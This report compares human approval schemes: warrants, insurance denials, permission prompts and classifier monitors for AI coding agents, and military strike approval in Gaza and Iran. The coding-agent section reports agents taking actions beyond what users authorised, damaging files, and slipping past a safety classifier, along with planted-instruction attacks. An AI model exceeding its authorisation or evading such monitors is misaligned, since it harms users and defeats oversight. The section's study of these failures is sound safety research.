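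Approvals can be checked by looking for errors afterwards. Researchers have tried this by rereading warrants from Utah and, in an earlier study, nearly 250 drug warrants from San Diego. The US Justice Department also found warrants without probable cause when it investigated the Louisville police after Breonna Taylor's death. Appeals and court rulings are easier to count but miss most errors. Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. In criminal cases, American courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith, so a defendant may gain nothing by proving that the judge should not have approved it.

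De Figueiredo and colleagues propose that a second judge occasionally review everything a colleague decides within a randomly chosen hour. Judges who knew a colleague might check their work would have a reason to read more carefully. Another option is for a group of judges, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers to discuss a selection of past decisions. Showing judges their own review times might also help, because those the researchers spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

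Submitting deliberately flawed requests would test the approver most directly, because the tester knows in advance that they should be refused. Neither case includes such a test, but the US Government Accountability Office has run one elsewhere. In 2017 it reported that it had invented a federal police agency, applied for surplus military equipment and obtained more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million. The approvers' paperwork would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know the agency was fictitious.

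A few deliberately flawed requests can separate careful approvers from careless ones. Given five of them, someone who signs everything will approve them all, while someone who catches 80% of flawed requests will do so only about once in 3,000 times, if the tests are independent. For search warrants, a court would have to authorise the tests in advance, because an officer can't lawfully swear to invented facts. It would also have to stop any resulting warrant before police used it. An insurer could test its doctors more easily by adding claims to the queue whose files clearly show that the patient needed the medical test, because a doctor who never opens the files would deny them all.

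## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how 1,053 people responded to a dangerous command deliberately placed among a coding agent's requests for permission. A coding agent is an AI model that works on a software project by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Before a risky step, the program can pause and ask the user for permission. The user who approves these requests also wants the work finished, and may get dozens or hundreds of them in a day.

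### Which actions need approval

Coding agents usually sort actions into tiers by how much damage each action can do. Reading a file changes nothing, though it can expose a password. Developers can usually undo an edit to a project file because they keep earlier versions. A command can do much more damage, such as deleting a database, and a network request can send private data outside the user's control.

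The table shows how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats these tiers. In manual mode, the user decides, according to Anthropic's documentation. In auto mode, a classifier, a separate AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky, makes most of the decisions.

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit a project file | Prompt | Allowed |
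| Run a command | Prompt, unless the command only reads | Classifier, unless a narrow rule allows it |
| Reach the network | Prompt if it takes a command | Classifier |

A user who answers "don't ask again" turns a per-use approval into a standing approval. This approval lasts until the session ends for edits, but is permanent within that project for a command. Anthropic offers this answer only when the prompt can display everything the answer would allow. Deleting certain critical folders needs fresh approval even if the user has a rule that allows the command.

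Administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, turn auto mode off, and add rules that block an action even when an employee asks for it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), settings stored inside a project can't turn on auto mode, so downloading a stranger's project won't turn it on for the developer. These controls apply to individual actions, whereas OpenAI approves customers for access to its cyber models.

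### One bug fix in both modes

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a hotel booking site that shows every date a day late. In manual mode, the agent reads the date code without asking permission. It proposes a change to one file, and she allows edits for the rest of the session. When it asks to run the site's tests, she chooses "don't ask again" for that command. The tests need a missing package, so the agent prompts her a third time to approve the installation. Its fourth prompt is for permission to upload the fix to the team's shared code. She refuses and attaches a note telling it to use a separate branch, a copy where colleagues can review the change first.

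In auto mode she might see no prompts. The edit goes ahead because it is inside the project. The classifier should allow the installation if the project already lists the package as a requirement. It should block a direct upload to the main version of the code, because that would skip her colleagues' review. The agent would receive the reason for the block and could upload to its own branch instead.

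### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August post gives 97%. Neither post states the sample or period, so the rise may only reflect a different way of counting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users ran roughly 20% of their sessions on full automatic approval, without approving any action by hand. The share rose above 40% as users gained experience, after about 750 sessions according to The Decoder.

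Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Many users had therefore given up per-use approval before Anthropic changed the default.

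### Approval fatigue or harmless requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many of them. Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97% suggests that many users click through by reflex. As with the surveillance court, the rate alone isn't enough to establish this. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. A careful user who refuses those five and 25 others she doesn't want approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but he will probably let all five dangerous commands through.

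A competing explanation is that people approve nearly everything because nearly everything is harmless, and that experienced users supervise by interrupting the agent instead. The February study gives this some support. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude itself classified the actions, and a reversible action, such as taking a website down for an hour, may still do harm.

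Anthropic hired professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

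These figures probably exaggerate how careless developers are with their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall. And Anthropic published the result to justify a product change. Still, if developers protecting their own code were three times as likely to refuse, they would approve about 59% of harmful commands. Even if most requests are harmless, permission prompts would then be a weak safeguard, because most of the harmful ones would get through.

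Interrupting a coding agent is a form of supervision, but developers use it more commonly to correct the agent's course than to stop risky commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, and 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but one that deletes a database can finish before anybody reacts, so interrupting can't replace approval for that kind of action.

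The same survey found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This last difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with other safeguards, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what agents did.

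Some users say they save their attention for risky requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. While 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People may overestimate how well this selective checking works, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

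### What the prompt tells the user

Users can't properly judge a request if the prompt leaves out important information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative common format. A short command can start a long script, and the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

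*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because they leave out cases where a prompt prevented harm.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to have better information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows.

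Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing rather than code.

| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
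| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, with an estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the range runs from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. Real users would probably do worse in every format, because half the requests participants saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to stay alert than a developer who sees one unsafe request in several hundred.

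Better prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take up 55 minutes of a developer's day. Few developers would put up with that to run routine tests, even though 33 seconds is short compared with the three minutes a Utah judge typically spends on a search warrant.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's auto mode lets software make most permission decisions. Reads and edits inside the project go ahead automatically, and a classifier checks nearly everything else before it runs. A quick first check, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, clears most actions. Anything it flags gets a slower check in which the model reasons about the action. More than twenty rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and skipping review.

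The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages because they might include planted instructions. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent about suspicious text.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. It therefore asks for a person's consent only in exceptional cases, whereas every other scheme so far has required it.

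Anthropic has published several error rates, some for an earlier version of the classifier.

| Test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's own use | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what staff had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
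| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% missed, down from 12% |

The 17% miss rate best reflects everyday use because it comes from actions taken in real work. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning to let the agent overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's automatic checks on its cyber models have a similar problem.

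The classifier did far better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, while they refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But careful experts differ from the average tester, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

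Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm. A session might also get flagged because of an action that the classifier then blocked, which would make auto mode look safer.

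In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the evaluation shows less about the classifier than the auto mode result suggests.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that a later version extended this to every plan. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

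### Do fewer prompts get closer attention?

The only controlled test of whether removing routine permission prompts makes users examine the rest more closely found no such effect, although one would be expected if users tire of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

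One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the seven excessive ones. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, even though they made up most of its prompts. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, got 10.9 prompts on average, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about.

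The third group's rate partly reflects selection, because people who objected to a kind of action could ban it outright and never see a prompt. But even counting those bans, the group stopped only 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

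Yan's study is a weak test of fatigue because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Some participants may also have been glad of the lounge pass. Anthropic's testers worked through longer sessions, but they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, and this later fell to 5%. Showing fewer prompts might prevent that decline, but it wouldn't by itself make people more careful than they were at the start.

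When there are fewer prompts, users have time for more informative ones, just as the FBI's attorneys had time to examine each request when there were fewer searches. Ten prompts a day in the most informative format that Hossain and colleagues tested would take about five and a half minutes in total. Asking users about larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although someone who rejects a plan may just want a different design.

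Anthropic's posts on auto mode don't report how users respond to the prompts that remain. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, and a prompt after repeated blocks should be rarer. A developer might take such a prompt as a serious warning or as another false alarm. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous command in one of these prompts and comparing the refusal rate with the testers' 13.6%.

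## Strike approvals tiered by expected civilian deaths

Because an air strike cannot be undone, some armed forces require more senior commanders to approve strikes that are expected to kill more civilians. After October 2023, Israel raised the number of expected civilian deaths per strike that mid-ranking officers could approve in Gaza, while software helped its analysts find targets faster.

### How an estimate chooses the approver

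Under the law of war, a commander may attack a military target even if civilians will die, unless the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule, called proportionality, sets no numerical limit. Planners predict the harm using a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out the American procedure and the rules for a list of protected sites. A later edition (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) divides the estimate into five levels, the last of which is a casualty analysis.

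Suppose planners want to destroy a militia's radio station on the ground floor of a block of flats. They expect 16 residents to be at home in the evening and a large bomb to kill half of them. The local commander may approve strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, so this one, with an estimate of eight, must go to a general. If the planners instead choose a smaller bomb that would kill a quarter of the residents, the estimate falls to four and the local commander can decide. The limit would then have saved lives without anybody refusing a request. But planners who wanted to avoid the general could also keep the large bomb and assume that only ten residents are at home, which would lower the estimate to five.

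The United States and its allies developed such a limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. According to Lawfare, it was partly meant to give commanders a proportionality rule they could apply under the stress of battle. In the later war against Islamic State, a commander whose strike would probably exceed the value had to seek approval from a higher authority. Defense Daily reports that this could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander or the defence secretary. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, said the value was typically zero for a strike on a low-level enemy commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. He needed special permission from the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

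American leaders also moved the threshold. Six unnamed defence officials told Military Times (2016) about a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location. From late 2015, the Pentagon let the general running the war approve riskier strikes that had needed Central Command's consent, because a target could disappear while he waited. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018.

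### Who could approve which strikes in Gaza

Most of the public evidence on Israel's limits comes from two investigations. The New York Times published the larger one in December 2024, and Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises it in detail. The Times reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets, according to Reuters.

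The earlier investigation, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. The Guardian also published their accounts, but according to The Conversation, the Guardian's report used the same sources, so it isn't separate confirmation.

| Period | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Usually no civilians at risk, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more | New York Times, via Ynet |
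| 7 October 2023, from 1 pm | Up to 20 civilians per strike, approved by mid-ranking officers | New York Times, via Ynet |
| First week of the war | 15 civilians for each low-ranking militant | One officer, in +972 Magazine |
| 8 to 10 October | 500 civilians a day across all strikes, then no daily limit | New York Times, via Ynet |
| After about a week | Five civilians per low-ranking militant, then a higher number again | The same officer |
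| From November 2023 | Half the earlier limit for low-priority targets | New York Times, via Ynet |
| Strikes on senior commanders | More than 100 civilians in some cases | Both investigations |

The figures for the first week differ, perhaps because limits varied between units or because the officer misremembered. Another of the six officers gave a figure of 20. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military, quoted in the NZ Herald, put the 2014 limit at one civilian for a high-level militant. All the accounts indicate that the limit rose steeply.

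Under the new order, officers could bomb ordinary Hamas fighters at home with their families and no longer had to wait until they were alone outside. Two strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show how practice changed. Before striking his house in 2014, the military phoned his neighbours to warn them, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023, it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family.

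The most direct evidence that the limit affected what officers did comes from a few days when it was lower. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that when the limit fell to five, attacking became "really difficult", because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't include a count of cancelled strikes.

Data on deaths are consistent with the looser limits having a large effect, but can't isolate it. Airwars, a London-based monitor, recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, nearly five times as many as it had found in any comparable period elsewhere (*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*). But Israel also dropped nearly 30,000 munitions early in the war, more than in the following eight months combined, so the number of deadly strikes would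 probably have risen even under the old limits. The later decline also has a competing explanation, as another of the six officers said the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save munitions.

The Israeli military confirmed to the Times that its rules for approving strikes had changed, but said it had consistently used lawful methods. A senior officer told the paper that leaders believed Israel faced an existential threat and had to hit thousands of targets quickly, which meant delegating decisions normally reserved for senior command. An article for JINSA, an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, argues that delegating the decision doesn't show indifference to civilians, because the order let commanders refrain from attacks as well as carry them out.

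The article is right that a limit of 20 does not oblige officers to use it, but some may have treated it as settling whether to strike. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the American military academy at West Point, told the Times that mid-level officers might have read the daily limit of 500 as a quota, although Israeli officers described it as a precaution. The number of strikes that the newly empowered officers refused would help show how they treated the limits, but neither investigation provides it.

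### Twenty seconds for each suspected militant

The limits cap how many bystanders may die, but an approver must also know whether the target is a militant. According to the six officers, a system called Lavender compared almost everybody in Gaza with known members of the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and scored each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings as targets.

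In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior militant before the army could attack him at home. About two weeks into this one, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists. For junior militants, the sources say, the only human check on identity was whether the person was male, because the armed groups have no women. B. said he had "zero added value as a human", spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

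This check could catch a mistake if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked the wrong man. B. said the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the system followed the phone. If 10% of the 37,000 were marked by mistake, 3,700 of them didn't belong to either group's armed wing. The number of those people the army attacked is unknown.

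At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the time the superintendent in the invented police scheme spent on one request, it would take nearly 6,200 hours. Another intelligence officer defended the short check, arguing that in war nobody has time to investigate every junior militant and that the army had to accept some mistakes.

By relying on the sample, the army had in effect given standing approval to the software's output. Such a test is more like reviewing a weapon before fielding it than approving a strike. The army had also tested the system at a particular setting, but B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. The system rated these people less likely to be militants, so the 90% from the sample may not have applied to them.

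Approval involved more than the 20 seconds. B. said a strike still depended on an examination of collateral damage, and the Israeli military says a commander makes the final decision. But the sources also say this examination compared the expected deaths with a fixed number and didn't weigh the individual case. A commander who received a name and a number of expected deaths might have found nothing to question.

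### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF (2024), on a page updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. It also says that its procedures forbid approving strikes by category. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in it. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using an AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

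That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the commander of an Israeli military AI centre. In footage and slides obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also stressed that people make the decisions. The evidence that Israel had built such software is therefore fairly strong.

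The evidence about the checks is weaker. Fortune (2024) noted that nobody had verified the officers' accounts, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's memory, whereas in Utah a computer recorded how long judges took. But the military's statements mainly describe what its rules require, and don't include figures for how long analysts spent on each suggestion or how many they rejected. Such figures would do more to rebut the officers than another description of the procedure.

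### A higher limit and a shorter check

Before the war, a strike expected to kill 12 civilians would have needed a senior commander's approval, but after 7 October 2023 a mid-ranking officer could approve it. Raising the limit gives the decision to a lower rank, but doesn't by itself make approval a formality, because the officer could still study the evidence for half an hour and refuse.

Cutting the identity check to 20 seconds doesn't change the limit of 20 expected civilian deaths or the officer who signs the approval. But nobody has properly examined whether the targeted man is a militant, so the approval is nominal on that point. An investigator can find a change in the limit by reading the orders, as the Times did when it established the hour one took effect. She would find a shortened check only if she knew what each officer opened before approving and for how long.

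The two changes also harm different people. Restoring the old limit would protect a militant's neighbours but wouldn't help a man who lives alone and whom the software has wrongly marked. He would need a careful identity check, which wouldn't protect the neighbours of a real militant. When both safeguards are weak, an officer may accept 12 civilian deaths to kill a man wrongly identified as a fighter, and the strike then has no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

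### Counting civilians by their phones

A limit on expected deaths also depends on a good estimate. In earlier operations, Israeli officers usually tracked who was in a particular building. The Times found that after October 2023 they often used a simple statistical model that relied mainly on phone activity across a wide area. The NZ Herald reports that software also counted people in drone footage.

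Suppose 24 people normally live in a building, and phone activity in the neighbourhood has dropped by three quarters. The model would estimate that six people are in the building. If the families in the building stayed while their neighbours left, the true number is 24, which is above the limit of 20. A mid-ranking officer could then approve a strike that should have gone to someone more senior, and the paperwork would look correct.

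Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that phone data was especially unreliable in Gaza for judging whether residents had left, because Israel had cut the power lines and the war had badly damaged the phone network. A family whose phones had run out of charge could appear to have left. In June 2025, +972 Magazine alleged that the Israeli army was relying on an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate when it declared neighbourhoods clear of residents before bombing them, and that these strikes had killed hundreds of civilians within weeks.

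### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to more than 170 people. The strike has received more official scrutiny than any other recent strike in which AI may have played a part.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000, or roughly 430 a day. The rate was lower in Gaza, where Israel had hit over 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran for an hour would have required 42 people working around the clock.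 But planners had probably prepared many of those targets beforehand, so the daily total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one.

The site in Minab had once belonged to a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the target was military.

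An error of this kind can defeat any scheme based on expected deaths. If the database lists a school as a naval building, planners will probably expect few civilians to die there, so their estimate won't send the strike to a higher approver. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether a human had verified the target. Human verification would offer little assurance if that person had used seven-year-old pictures. Target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, is optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

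Accounts of the software's role conflict. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. In September, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relayed a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which would be a case of automation bias. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

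In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a different account from CNN. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If they are right, the software worked in this respect. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a program other than Maven.

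There is good evidence that the record was outdated, but it isn't clear that AI selected the school. Earlier reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day don't show that the school was one of them. Palantir has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Such tools might have caught this error, if officers had had time to act on a warning.

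Two outside bodies have assessed the strike, but neither settled what the software did. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission, whose findings aren't binding, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd.

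### Checking estimates against deaths

To find out whether tiered approval works, an auditor would need the estimated civilian deaths for each strike, the approver's name and decision, and the actual civilian deaths. The Israeli military told the Guardian that commanders must judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results. That is a fair way to judge one commander, because even a good estimate can turn out to be wrong.

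This is a poor reason not to compare estimates with results over many strikes. If planners expected five civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes, the total should be about 500. A total of 1,500 would show that the method badly underestimated deaths and that many of the strikes had probably needed a more senior approver. Defense Daily describes the same argument in the United States, where adjusting the model could correct systematic underestimates and stop overestimates from blocking strikes needlessly.

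Israel doesn't appear to have routinely compared its estimates of civilian deaths with the actual numbers. The Jerusalem Post reports that The Times found the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes or to punish officers for wrongdoing. The military says it investigates exceptional incidents. Those investigations may establish what went wrong in the worst cases but can't show whether estimates for ordinary strikes were accurate. Airwars independently counts deaths, such as the 126 to 143 civilians reported killed in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. Without the military's estimate for that strike, an outsider can't tell whether officers expected so many deaths or made a mistake.

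Outsiders have seen few of the Israeli records. Journalists obtained some military documents, and in May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data that the military had posted online by mistake.

The US Congress receives an annual report on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's August 2026 edition (Department of War, 2026) includes updates on operations in 2018 and 2023, so a count can change years after a strike. Congress would also need the planners' original estimates to judge whether they had predicted the deaths. Checking also requires staff. A year before the strike in Minab, *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake* (Finkelstein, 2025) opposed planned cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme.

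An auditor with access to the estimates could also look for a cluster just below the limit. If many strikes had an estimate of 19 or 20 deaths and hardly any had 21 or 22, planners had probably adjusted something to avoid a higher approver. They might have chosen smaller bombs, as the approval rule intends, or lowered the estimates without changing the strikes. Comparing those estimates with the actual deaths would help show which they had done.

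## Autonomous weapons review and a supplier's limits at the Pentagon

Officers who approve air strikes decide about one target at a time. For some autonomous weapons, the Pentagon also requires senior officials to approve the weapon itself, once before formal development and again before troops use it. In 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court over two limits the company wanted to keep on military use of its AI.

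### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense sets out its rules for weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

Suppose the army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield for six hours and attacks any tank of a certain model. The operator selects the area and the model, but the software selects the tank, so the drone is autonomous and needs senior review. If the operator had to select a particular tank or formation first, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt, even if it then flew to the target by itself.

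| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, outside the exemptions below | Drone that hunts for tanks | Before development and before use |
| Semi-autonomous | Missile that homes in on a ship an operator selected | Exempt |
| Supervised autonomous defence of bases or crewed vehicles against objects, in sudden or massed attacks | Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Exempt |
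| Supervised autonomous defence of uncrewed vehicles against objects | Gun that protects a robot boat from drones | Exempt |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Microwave device that stops a car's engine | Exempt |
| Cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles | | Directive does not apply |

Exempt weapons still go through testing and a legal review. The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon, and the service that wants the weapon makes that judgement first. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when the service asks. FBI users had similar freedom when they marked a search as foreign. The directive calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, so an auditor with access to the records could check those decisions.

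Software that finds and ranks targets doesn't trigger senior review either, as long as an operator still decides which ones to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision. If an American officer spent 20 seconds on it, as one Israeli officer said he did in Gaza, the weapon could still count as semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the steps from finding a target to striking it, known as the kill chain, as a weapon system in its own right.

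### Who approves, and what they check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before troops use it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve it in place of the research official.

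In the first review, officials mostly examine designs and plans. They must verify that the weapon would let commanders exercise appropriate judgement and would stop or request the operator's input if it couldn't finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, that the developers have planned realistic tests, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

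The second review requires evidence that the weapon works. The officials check how it performed in realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to interfere, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check that operators are properly trained, that lawyers have finished their review, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.

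The result is a standing approval for a type of weapon. The weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside the scope of that approval. If the army wanted its tank-hunting drone to attack lorries in a city, for example, it would probably have to apply again.

Early research on autonomous weapons needs no approval. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that even the most advanced programmes were still experimental, so they hadn't yet reached the first review.

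### The directive doesn't require approval of each shot

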